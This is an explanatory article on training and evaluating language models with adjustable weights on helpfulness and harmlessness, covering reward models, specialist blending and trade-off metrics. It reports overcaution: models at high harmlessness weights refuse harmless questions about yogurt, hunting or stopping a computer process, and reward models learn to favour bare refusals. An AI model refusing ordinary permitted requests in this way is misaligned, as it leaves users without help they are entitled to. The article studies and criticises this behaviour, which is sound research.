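# Evaluating language models when helpfulness or harmlessness is given more weight

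## What does it mean to give helpfulness or harmlessness more weight?

Before releasing a language model as an assistant, developers usually put it through preference training, in which people's choices between responses shape how the model answers. Much of this training aims to make responses helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is, roughly, how well a response does what the user asked, and harmlessness is how far it avoids contributing to harms such as injury, crime and abuse. These goals can conflict. A full answer to a question about making an illegal drug, for example, is dangerous because it is useful to the person asking. Some researchers therefore build models with an adjustable weight on each quality, and testing such a model means finding out what changing the weights actually does.

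### From comparisons to a tuned model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a procedure that much later work builds on. A paid online worker types a message (a prompt), sees two responses from a model and picks one. The researchers use tens of thousands of these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give the response the worker picked the higher score. Only differences between scores are meaningful. In this set-up, a one-point lead means a predicted 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response, and a two-point lead means 88%. The language model then writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This last step is reinforcement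 learning, so the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores alone may learn to exploit them, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. So trainers subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the tuned model's word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A strong penalty keeps models trained with different weights close to the same starting model, so they cannot differ much from each other.

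Some methods don't need a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as part of a wider family of methods, including some that train the language model directly on the comparisons. Even then, reward models tend to be used in testing. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, train without one, then grade their models' outputs with two ready-made scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm.

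### What the two words mean in the data

In these experiments "helpful" and "harmless" mean whatever the annotators' instructions and choices made them mean, and the datasets differ.

Bai and colleagues mostly let their workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and collected the two kinds of judgment separately. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response. The other response counted as the better one, so a "harmless" response in this dataset is only the less harmful of two.

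In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that workers had implicitly marked as the harmless option. They judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model repeated the question, misunderstood it or produced nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had chosen them because the alternative was worse. A reward model trained on such choices could well learn that failing to answer is a good way to be harmless, and giving harmlessness more weight would then encourage more of these failures.

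*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset from Peking University, defines the terms more precisely. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, producing more than 360,000 comparisons for each. Helpfulness here means quality, clarity and relevance, regardless of harm. In the paper's example, a detailed, accurate procedure for synthesising methamphetamine counts as both helpful and extremely harmful. A response counts as harmless only if the question and answer together carry no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. In the harmlessness ranking, responses that meet this standard always rank above those that don't.

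People disagree a lot even when they have written criteria. The BeaverTails annotators agreed with each other on 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness ones, where random choices would give 50% agreement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers about 63% of the time.

Before any weight is applied, a reward model adds a further step between the words "helpful" and "harmless" and human judgement. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) state that the reward model which scores an objective, meaning any quality a model is trained towards, also defines it. Their two reward models learned from Anthropic's comparisons, and they use the same pair to score responses to BeaverTails prompts. The working meaning of "harmless" for those prompts therefore comes from Anthropic's comparisons, not directly from BeaverTails' 14 harm categories.

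### Why the objectives conflict on some prompts and not on others

In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) define two objectives as conflicting on a pair of responses when each favours a different response. Whether two objectives conflict therefore depends on what the user asked and which responses are being compared.

For most everyday requests, the choice of weight matters little. Chen and colleagues show how a model trained at two different weights responds to someone who accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing had happened. With harmlessness at 0.8, the model advises the person to apologise, listen and take responsibility. With harmlessness at 0.5, it gives the same advice in a chattier tone and adds a tip about avoiding future accidents. The model doesn't have to leave out anything useful, because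 no useful answer to this message is dangerous. The choice matters more when someone asks for help with a crime, because the detail that would make the response useful is also what would make it harmful.

Even then, a model can be harmless without giving a bare refusal. *PsychoSafe* (2026) argues that the trade-off need not be zero-sum, because a model can decline a request and still offer support or point to help. Bai and colleagues had a similar ideal, which they nicknamed the "hostage negotiator", of a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. If training includes no such responses, the model is left to choose between complying and refusing, and helpfulness and harmlessness seem to conflict more than they have to.

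Prompts that only look dangerous also cause problems. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, to illustrate over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests. Refusing to answer this question makes nobody safer, but a reward model that has learned to favor refusals may still give the refusal a high harmlessness score.

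To measure how common conflict is overall, Lee and colleagues took responses from a model not yet tuned for either objective and checked how often their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The two models agreed on 26% of pairs, both on BeaverTails prompts and on Anthropic's prompts. Two unrelated scorers would agree on half, so the disagreement is systematic. By contrast, two scorers for summaries, one grading quality and the other faithfulness to the source, agreed 44% of the time, which is close to unrelated. Some of the disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness may, however, come from quirks of these two particular reward models.

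### The tension Anthropic observed

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem early in training, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed slight displeasure. They attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can probably score very well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is far easier to learn than being useful. They also blamed their own data. Workers always continued the conversation from the more harmful response, so the data contained no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests after the first turn. Part of the tension they recorded between helpfulness and harmlessness therefore comes from how they collected the comparisons. They partly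 fixed the exaggerated replies by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

They also measured the tension in the reward models. They varied the share of harmlessness data from none to all in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other kind, which means it usually scored the wrong response higher. Models trained on mixtures did reasonably well on both. In another test, they kept the data fixed and multiplied the harmlessness part of the training loss by a factor between 1 and 10, an early form of weighting. When the factor went from 1 to 10, the smallest reward model, with 13 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness. The largest, with 52 billion, lost only 1.5%, which suggests that the trade-off shrinks as models get larger,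 at least in reward models.

Newer work on the same data found the same pattern. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's helpful comparisons, its harmless ones or both. On safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, where the right choice is to answer, the harmlessness-only models chose correctly 5.8% of the time. On the matching questions that do deserve a refusal, they chose correctly 98.7% of the time, so they preferred the refusal almost regardless of the question. Training on both kinds of data did not fully combine the two skills. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the mixed models got only 57% right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. The models were all small ones from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, so given Anthropic's finding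 about size, larger models may lose less.

### The weight and the curve it traces

A weight is a number from 0 to 1 that states how much an objective counts. The weights of all objectives sum to 1, so with two objectives, raising one weight lowers the other: if harmlessness is at 0.8, helpfulness is at 0.2. A specialist is a model trained on one objective alone, which gives that objective a weight of 1. *Constitutional AI* (2022) compares purely helpful specialists with models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness feedback, which were significantly more harmless. Training typically multiplies each reward model's score by its objective's weight and adds the results. To vary the weight when the model is in use, some researchers train a new model for every setting, and others blend specialists in the chosen proportions. Lee and colleagues train a single model that takes the weight as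 plain text in front of the prompt, in the form "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

One of their examples uses a tuned version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and a BeaverTails prompt about which animals the user can hunt for fun. With harmlessness at 0 and helpfulness at 1, the model lists deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, small game, elk, moose and bear, and describes hunting as an exciting way to spend time outdoors. With both weights at 0.5, it gives a similar list but includes advice to check local laws and get the proper licences, and describes hunting as rewarding if done safely and responsibly. With harmlessness at 1, the whole response is "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

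The response changes less between weights of 0 and 0.5, where it adds a caution and drops the larger game, than between 0.5 and 1, where it becomes a refusal. Three responses are too few to show where between 0.5 and 1 the model stops answering. It is also debatable whether the refusal prevents any harm, since hunting deer with a licence is legal in many places. We can't conclude much more from one prompt that the researchers picked as an illustration.

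Researchers run the model on a set of test prompts at many settings, such as the eleven that Lee and colleagues use, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They average the scores on each objective at each setting and plot the result as a point, with one objective on each axis. The line through those points is the trade-off curve. The Pareto front contains only the points for which no other attainable point scores higher on one objective and at least as high on the rest. If one setting averaged 1.0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on harmlessness, and another averaged 0.8 and 0.4, the second would be off the front because the first scores higher on both. Papers often label the measured curve a "Pareto front", although it shows only what one method reached and may include points that other attainable points beat.

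### What the evidence has to answer

In the hunting example, the model's behaviour matches the weight at three settings. To be a usable control, the weight would also have to work across many prompts and at the settings in between, so that raising the weight on harmlessness reliably produces more harmless responses.

A model could pass that test and still be of little use. If a modest increase in the harmlessness weight turned most answers into refusals, the weight would be working, but the user would have lost nearly all of the model's help. An evaluation therefore has to measure separately how much of the down-weighted objective remains. The caution at 0.5 took very little away from the answer the would-be hunter received, whereas the refusal at 1 left no answer at all.

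The other two answers depend on whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. Lee and colleagues found that on Anthropic's prompts, at settings that favour harmlessness, models refused questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, but a held-out scorer, which had played no part in the training, gave them low ones. Someone who looked only at the training scores could therefore conclude that a model had become safer when it was refusing to discuss yogurt.

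## What does a particular weight ask the model to do?

How a model behaves at a harmlessness weight of 0.8 depends partly on the scales of the reward models, the starting model and how strongly training penalises drift from it. It also depends on whether the model was trained at that weight or made by blending specialist models, on the assumption that the blend would behave in line with the weight.

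### The weighted objective and its solution

The sum of a response's weighted scores is its weighted return. Trainers look for the model with the highest average of

weighted return − β × drift from the starting model

The positive number β (beta) sets the penalty for each unit of drift, or KL divergence. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats the objective with this penalty as the standard one for training on several human preferences at once.

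If a model could give any probability to any response, the objective would have an exact solution, which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, build their method on:

new probability = starting probability × exp(weighted return / β) ÷ Z

Here exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible responses to the prompt add up to 1. When a response's weighted return rises by β, its probability relative to the other responses grows by a factor of about 2.7.

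### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks how burglars open locked doors. For simplicity, assume there are only three possible responses and the starting model is equally likely to give each. A full answer scores 2 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. A cautious answer, which explains the general idea and how to protect a door, scores 1 on both. A refusal scores −2 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Let β be 0.5.

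With both weights at 0.5, the weighted returns are 0 for the full answer, 1 for the cautious one and 0 for the refusal. Dividing by β gives 0, 2 and 0, and the exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1. The cautious answer therefore gets 7.39 out of 9.39, or about 79%. With harmlessness weighted at 0.8, the weighted returns are −1.2, 1 and 1.2, and the refusal gets the largest share, about 60%.

| Harmlessness weight | Full answer | Cautious answer | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
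|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% | 1.88 | −1.64 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 0.5% | 1.58 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.5% | 40% | 60% | −0.78 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% | −1.64 | 1.88 |

Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 doubles average harmlessness but lowers average helpfulness from 0.79 to −0.78. The full answer was already rare at 0.5, so most of the change comes from refusals replacing cautious answers. The two are equally likely at a weight of 0.75, and above that the refusal is more likely.

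Equal changes in the weight don't produce equal changes in behaviour. Average helpfulness falls by 0.41 between weights of 0.5 and 0.6, by 0.61 between 0.7 and 0.8, and by 0.34 between 0.9 and 1. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) derive a formula for how fast the scores change with the weight for a single prompt. Roughly, they change fastest at weights where the model still divides its probability between responses with very different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, such as a cautious answer and a refusal.

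The refusal rate depends just as much on β and the starting model as on the weight. If β is 5 instead of 0.5, the drift penalty is much stronger, and raising the harmlessness weight from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the refusal's share only from 31% to 39%. If the starting model gave the refusal 10% of the time and the other two responses 45% each, a harmlessness weight of 0.8 with the original β would produce refusals 25% of the time instead of 60%.

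### Why a weight means nothing without the reward scales

If the harmlessness reward model used a scale three times as wide, the three responses would score −6, 3 and 6, and their ranking would stay the same. But at a weight of 0.5, the weighted returns would become −2, 2 and 2, and the cautious answer and the refusal would tie at just under 50% each. On the old scale, they tied at a weight of 0.75. A weight can therefore be interpreted only alongside the reward scales, and giving two objectives equal weights doesn't necessarily give them equal influence.

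Lowering the harmlessness weight to 0.25 restores the balance between the objectives, but the probability of the cautious answer is now 91% rather than the earlier 79%, because the weighted returns have grown relative to β.

Researchers handle the scale of reward scores in different ways. Yang and colleagues rescale each objective's scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training data. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, rescale each reward to run roughly from 0 to 1. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, found that scores from their own reward models and from a publicly released one differed by a factor of 5, so they multiplied one set by 5 to match the other. Lee and colleagues train their model on the raw scores.

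When scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a few extreme scores can squeeze all the ordinary responses into a narrow range. Scaling by the standard deviation is usually less affected. A harmlessness weight of 0.8 can therefore favour quite different behaviour in two papers that scale scores differently, even when both use the same prompts.

### One training run per weight

The most direct way to apply a weight is to train a separate model for it. The researchers fix the weight, run reinforcement learning on the weighted return with the drift penalty, save the result, and return to the starting model for the next weight. Later papers often use these models as the standard to match because every intermediate weight gets its own optimisation.

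The main drawback is computing time. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, eleven runs took 102 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 19 hours to train two specialists. More objectives make the problem much worse. When Zhong and colleagues tested a model with ten objectives, they needed 715 combinations of weights, even though they varied each weight in steps as large as 0.25. A coarse grid isn't always safe either, because a small change in the weight can sometimes change the best model a lot.

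At a harmlessness weight of exactly 1, helpfulness adds nothing to the weighted return. If a bare refusal and a refusal that recommends a locksmith get the same harmlessness score, training rewards them equally, even though the second is more useful. A small positive weight on helpfulness would break the tie. Lee and colleagues note more generally that when every weight is positive, any attainable model that beats the model with the highest weighted return on one objective must do worse on another. This is not guaranteed when a weight is zero.

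### Blending specialists

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid the repeated runs by training one specialist model for each reward, all from the same instruction-following model. They then average the specialists parameter by parameter, in proportions set by the weight. If a parameter is 0.10 in the helpfulness specialist and 0.20 in the harmlessness specialist, it becomes 0.18 at a harmlessness weight of 0.8. The averaged model is the same size as one specialist, and changing the weight only requires averaging again.

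A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so nothing guarantees that the averaged model will behave like a compromise. Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on every objective, the averaged model scores at least as high as the same average of the specialists' scores. In the three-response example, the specialists average 1.88 and −1.64 for helpfulness, so an equal blend would have to score at least 0.12. This is a weak requirement, because a developer could get 0.12 by tossing a coin between the two specialists for each request, and the ideal solution gets 0.79. The second hypothesis is more demanding. It holds that the averaged models, taken together, cover the whole Pareto front.

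The paper's experiments broadly support both hypotheses, but its proof covers only a simplified case in which each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and all rewards share the same principal directions. This simplification may be a fair approximation when the specialists stay close to their shared starting point. The first hypothesis fails when networks learn from scratch.

Shi and colleagues give an example of how averaging can go wrong. Attention layers in language models use the product of two matrices to determine how much each word should draw on the others. Reversing the sign of both matrices doesn't change their product, so the model behaves the same. But an equal average of the original and reversed matrices is zero, so two models with identical behaviour can average to a broken one. This is unlikely to happen with specialists that start from the same parameters and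 change little.

Even where averaging works well, the best proportions may differ from the weight. Rame and colleagues prove only that, if the averaged models cover the Pareto front, some set of proportions gives the best model for each weight. They suggest either using the weight itself or trying several proportions on validation data. Shi and colleagues object that the correct proportions can depend on the weight in complicated ways. They also prove that, with the usual drift penalty, the best model in some cases isn't an average of the specialists.

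### Mixing the specialists' predictions

The method that Shi and colleagues propose, multi-objective decoding, also uses specialists but combines their predictions while they write. It has a firmer basis, which follows from the formula for the ideal solution. If the helpfulness specialist is fully trained, the probability it gives each response is proportional to

starting probability × exp(helpfulness score / β)

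The same holds for the harmlessness specialist and the harmlessness score. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiply the two together. The starting probability then has an exponent equal to the sum of the weights, which is 1, and the two scores add up inside the exponential in proportion to their weights. The product is proportional to

starting probability × exp(weighted return / β)

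This is the ideal solution for the chosen weight, and finding it doesn't require training a model at that weight or using a reward model.

This works well for the three responses. Each specialist gives the cautious answer only 12% of the time, but combining them at equal weights raises that to 79%, the same as before. The helpfulness specialist almost never refuses and the harmlessness specialist almost never gives the full answer, so multiplying their probabilities nearly eliminates both of those responses.

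The derivation requires the specialists to share a starting model and a value of β. If the harmlessness specialist had been trained with half the β, its scores would count double in the product, the same problem that mismatched reward scales cause. Real specialists also fall short of the ideal solution. Shi and colleagues prove that if each specialist's log-probabilities are within L of the ideal ones, the combined model loses at most 2 × exp(C) × L, where C bounds how far both the real and the ideal specialists diverge from the starting model. Small errors therefore do little harm as long as the specialists stay close to that model.

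The formula applies to whole responses, and computing Z is impractical because it would mean going through every response the model could write. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the researchers apply the rule to tokens instead. At each step, they raise each specialist's probability for every candidate token to the power of that specialist's weight, multiply the results for each token, and choose the token with the largest product.

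Choosing one token at a time only approximates the ideal solution. Suppose that the full and cautious answers both begin with "Sure", the refusal begins with "Sorry", and harmlessness has a weight of 0.8. The helpfulness specialist gives "Sure" a probability of 99.97%, mostly because of the full answer. The harmlessness specialist gives it 11.9%, almost entirely because of the cautious answer. The weighted products are 0.183 for "Sure" and 0.178 for "Sorry", so the token rule chooses "Sure" and goes on to the cautious answer. In the ideal solution, the refusal is the most likely response, at 60%. The token rule goes wrong because it combines the specialists' probabilities for "Sure" even though those probabilities come mostly from different responses. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may lower performance. Their method also has to run every specialist at every step.

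Neither method of combining specialists involves training on intermediate weights. Parameter averaging relies on the models between the specialists being good. There is a theoretical justification for the intermediate settings in multi-objective decoding, but it applies only to whole responses and well-trained specialists.

### Training one model on many weights

Other methods make the weight an input to a single model and vary it during training. Gupta and colleagues put it in the prompt. Each step of their method, MO-ODPO, goes as follows:

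1. Draw a set of weights at random, rounded to one decimal place.
2. Add an instruction in front of the user's prompt that lists each objective with its weight.
3. Have the model write two responses.
4. Score both with every reward model. The reward models see only the original prompt, so the stated weights can't influence the scores.
5. Calculate the two weighted returns and label the response with the higher one as preferred.
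6. Adjust the model to make the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to the starting model.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way of training on comparisons without reinforcement learning. For the cautious answer and the refusal from the example, the cautious answer is preferred at a harmlessness weight of 0.5 and the refusal at 0.8. Over many such pairs, the model can learn to connect the numbers in the instruction with different kinds of response.

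Training uses only which of the two weighted returns is higher, so a lead of 0.2 counts as much as a lead of 2. The size of the lead does matter in the formula for the ideal solution, so a model trained on these labels may not match that solution. Lee and colleagues point out that if the starting model always writes two nearly identical cautious answers, changing the weight will rarely change which one wins, and the model has little to learn from. They also note that if the rewards have different scales, the one that varies most decides the label, which is why Gupta and colleagues rescale them.

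Zhong and colleagues build the weight into the network. Their method, Panacea, leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable adapter to each of the model's large matrices. An adapter is a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number that sets its strength. In most of the experiments, eight of these numbers are learned and don't change with the weight. Each objective also has its own pattern, whose strength is the objective's weight times a learned scaling factor. The scaling is needed because the other strengths were typically between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled weight of 0.8 would be far larger.

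At every training step, the researchers draw random weights, insert them in all the adapters, and update the model on the resulting weighted objective. Using the model at a new setting then only requires inserting new weights. As in Rewarded Soups, the parameters change in a straight line as the weight changes, but Panacea also trains at points along that line, so training can correct an intermediate setting that works badly.

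Both methods therefore optimise for intermediate weights, but one set of parameters has to do well at all of them, and how often each weight is drawn affects the compromise. Gupta and colleagues got their best results by drawing all weights equally often for the helpfulness and harmlessness task, and by favouring extreme weights for summaries. Lee and colleagues explain why drawing weights from a fixed distribution can fail. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted return by some amount at 90% of the weights drawn and lowers it by the same amount at the other 10%. The average improves by 80% of that amount, so training favours the change even if the model already did worst at those 10%. Lee and colleagues' method instead keeps shifting the draws towards the weights where the current model does worst.

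The drift penalty can also affect a single model more than it affects a specialist. Where the single model's behaviour stays the same at every weight, each of its two objectives counts for only half on average, while a specialist's objective counts in full, so the same β is twice as strong relative to each reward. Lee and colleagues show that halving β would correct for this if the model ignored the weight completely. The correction is only rough for a model that responds to the weight.

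### Asking for scores

Yang and colleagues also write numbers in the prompt, but these are target scores. They score each response in an existing dataset on every objective and add the scores to that response's prompt. The model learns to reproduce each response from its prompt and scores, so someone can later request a response with, say, a high harmlessness score and a middling helpfulness score.

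Few responses in the dataset score well on every objective, so the researchers add a stage to generate more. They ask the model for the maximum score on all objectives but one and a random score on the remaining one. They then score the model's responses, discard any that fall below a threshold on every objective, and train the model again on the rest and some of the original data.

To use a weight with this model, someone has to convert it into target scores. With two objectives, Yang and colleagues set the target to the maximum score for any objective with a weight of at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the target falls in proportion to the weight, reaching the minimum score at a weight of 0. If scores run from −2 to 2, equal weights give both objectives a target of 2. With weights of 0.8 for harmlessness and 0.2 for helpfulness, the harmlessness target is still 2 and the helpfulness target falls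 to −0.4. Raising the harmlessness weight above 0.5 therefore lowers the helpfulness target without raising the harmlessness target.

The targets may also be unattainable. None of the three responses to the question about locked doors scores 2 on both objectives, so the model would have to generalise from combinations it has seen. A simpler rule would set each target in direct proportion to its weight, but at equal weights it would set both targets to a middling 0, even though a cautious answer scores 1 on both. Yang and colleagues derive their rule from an optimisation problem in which they assume the shape of the trade-off. Training does not maximise the weighted return at any weight, so the link between a weight and the right target scores is also an assumption.

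### Responses that no weight selects

Even perfect optimisation of a weighted sum can miss part of the Pareto front. For example, if the cautious answer scored −0.3 on both objectives and the other two responses kept their scores, the cautious answer would still be a reasonable compromise. It would also be on the front if the model had to choose a single response, because the full answer is less harmless and the refusal is less helpful.

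The cautious answer's weighted return is −0.3 at every weight, and one of the other responses always does better. The full answer and the refusal both get 0 when the weights are equal, and one of them gets more than 0 at any other setting. When β is 0.5, the cautious answer's probability is at most 22%, down from 33% in the starting model. On a plot of the three responses, the cautious answer lies in a dent, usually called a *concave* region. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), a paper on editing neural networks to meet requirements, describes the inability to find solutions in concave regions as a fundamental limitation of weighted sums.

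One reply is that a model can randomise. If it gives the full answer half the time and refuses otherwise, it averages 0 on both objectives, which beats −0.3 on both. Zhong and colleagues generalise this. For any two models, a third could choose between them at random for each response, and its average scores would lie on the straight line between theirs. The set of attainable averages is then convex, with no dents, so each point on its front can be reached with some weight.

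This holds for a single network only if the network can represent any probability distribution over responses. Zhong and colleagues consider that easy to satisfy because language models are so flexible. Lee and colleagues call it an idealisation, which seems the safer view. A real network uses the same limited set of parameters for every prompt, so changing the probabilities on one prompt tends to change them on others. Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that a language model's scores depend on its parameters so irregularly that no fixed set of weights can find all the best trade-offs. A developer could keep two models and choose between them at random, but that would not be a single network with an adjustable weight.

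Randomising may also be an unacceptable substitute. The coin toss has better average scores, but it gives a full answer to half the people who ask a dangerous question. Many developers would probably prefer the cautious answer every time, and average scores can't reflect that preference.

Rules other than a weighted sum can select the cautious answer. Zhong and colleagues also try the weighted Tchebycheff rule, which multiplies a response's shortfall from the best possible score on each objective by that objective's weight, then picks the response whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The best possible score here is 2 on both objectives. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 2 for the full answer, 2 for the refusal and 1.15 for the cautious answer, so the rule picks the cautious answer. Zhong and colleagues found the rule less suitable for reinforcement learning because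 it requires knowing the highest score a reward model can give, which is hard to determine. Replacing the weighted sum may also bring little improvement in practice. On a task of reducing bias in predictions, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* compared a weighted sum with a method that does not assume convexity. The two produced similar fronts, although the weighted sum required trying more weights to cover its front.

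## How is a trade-off curve measured?

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have no universally accepted way to assess how well a model's responses match a set of weights. Most papers still follow similar steps, which start with choosing test prompts and end with summarizing the plotted curve in a few numbers. Choices at each step can change which method looks best. The October 2026 tests of MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' single-model method, are a useful example because they compare five methods on four summaries.

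### From test prompts to points on a plot

Lee and colleagues take their prompts from the datasets' test sets, about 3,000 from BeaverTails and 8,500 from Anthropic's data. The prompts and scorers together limit how long a curve can be. When the researchers tested summaries with two scorers whose rankings were almost independent, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weight, and its curve shrank to a single point. Even models trained separately for each weight scored only slightly differently. A curve can therefore be short because the test involves little trade-off, rather than because the method failed.

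The starting model also affects the curve. Tan and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3.1 without safety training, because a released chat model would bring its own biases to the comparison. Zhong and colleagues made a similar choice because chat models were hard to steer towards helping with hazardous requests. These curves therefore show how changing the weight affects a fairly neutral model, and the curve for a commercial assistant might be much shorter.

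Next, the researchers choose a grid of weights. Lee and colleagues use their 11 settings for two objectives. For three objectives, they test 13 combinations of weights, including the corners, where one objective has all the weight, and points along the edges, where one objective has no weight. A full grid in steps of 0.1 would need 66 combinations. Tan and colleagues use only six weights for two objectives, from 0.1 to 0.9, which leaves out both ends of the curve.

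The model then answers every prompt at every weight, which produces about 33,000 responses per method for BeaverTails. Lee and colleagues stop each response at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), so the scores may reflect only the start of a long answer. Refusals usually fit within the limit, so the cut-off probably affects the helpful end of the curve most.

Each response gets separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, whatever the weights. The scores are only as accurate as the reward models that produce them, and averaging them over all the prompts can hide wide variation. When helpfulness and harmlessness are weighted equally, the method that Tan and colleagues propose has a mean helpfulness score of 1.93 on Anthropic's prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.90 across responses.

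The last step is to plot the points and remove the dominated ones. A point is dominated if another point scores better on one objective and at least as well on the rest. Removing these points makes the curve tidier, but a user can still choose the weights that produced them.

### Hypervolume

Suppose method A reaches average (helpfulness, harmlessness) scores of (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4) at helpfulness weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. None of these points dominates another, so all three stay on the trade-off curve.

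To calculate the hypervolume, draw a rectangle from a chosen bad reference point to each of the three points. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once. With two objectives, sort the points from most to least helpful and add up, for each one,

(helpfulness − reference helpfulness) × (harmlessness − harmlessness of the previous point)

For the first point, the reference point's harmlessness takes the place of the previous point's. If the reference point is (0, 0), method A's hypervolume is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 11. With three objectives, the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

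Hypervolume is larger for sets of points with high scores and a wide range of compromises. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey, explains that if every point in one set has an equal or better counterpart in a second set, but not vice versa, the second set always has the larger hypervolume.

Adding a point can raise the hypervolume but never lower it, so a fair comparison tests every method at the same number of weights. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) test their own method at eleven weights but use only five for the models trained separately for each weight. For helpfulness and harmlessness together, they report a hypervolume of 10.22 for their method and 9.05 for the separately trained models, a lead of 13%. On a straight trade-off line, with the reference point at the worst value on each axis, eleven evenly spaced points cover 20% more area than five, so some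 of the lead may come from testing more weights.

Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weight produced which point. If method A gave its most harmless responses at a helpfulness weight of 0.9 and its most helpful ones at 0.1, users would get the opposite of what they asked for, but the hypervolume would still be 11.

### Weighted returns over the grid

The average weighted return, which papers often call the inner product, does take the weights into account. If w is the helpfulness weight, it is the average over the grid of

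w × helpfulness at w + (1 − w) × harmlessness at w

Method A's weighted returns are 3.7, 3 and 3.7, which average 3.47. If the method responded to the weights in reverse, its returns would be 1.3, 3 and 1.3, and the average would fall to 1.87.

A good average can conceal one weight at which the model does badly. Lee and colleagues therefore report two more numbers:

- worst weighted return = the lowest weighted return on the grid
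- gap = the highest weighted return on the grid − the lowest

For method A, the worst weighted return is 3 and the gap is 0.7. The researchers consider a smaller gap better, since it can mean the model performs about equally well at all weights.

### Reach, evenness and distance from the best known front

Tan and colleagues also measure how far a curve reaches. For two objectives, their formula for maximum spread is

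√[(helpfulness range² + harmlessness range²) ÷ 2]

Method A has a range of 3 on both objectives, so its maximum spread is 3. A method can raise its maximum spread by getting worse, even though a larger value is supposed to be better. If A's most harmless point moved from (1, 4) to (−2, 4), that point would be less helpful and no more harmless, but the maximum spread would rise to 4.7.

Zhong and colleagues use sparsity to check how closely the points follow one another along the curve:

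sparsity = sum of squared distances between neighbouring points ÷ (number of objectives × number of neighbouring pairs)

Both of A's squared distances are 5, so its sparsity is 10 ÷ (2 × 2) = 2.5. Lower is better, so a model with the same scores at every weight would get a perfect 0. He and colleagues instead average the distances between all pairs of points and count a larger result as better. This measure tends to favour small grids, so the five-weight grid probably helped the separately trained models. They still scored lower, at 1.11 against 1.60.

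Inverted generational distance measures how closely a method approaches a reference front. It is the average distance from each point on that front to the nearest point the method reached, so lower is better. Ideally, the reference would be the true Pareto front, but Zhong and colleagues consider that impossible to find for language models. Tan and colleagues instead build the reference by pooling the points from all the methods they compare and keeping those that no other point dominates.

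Suppose method B reaches (5, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 5) at the same three weights. It does better than A at the extremes and worse in the middle. The pooled front is (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5). The distances from these points to method A's nearest points are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67. For B, they are 0, 1.41 and 0, an average of 0.47.

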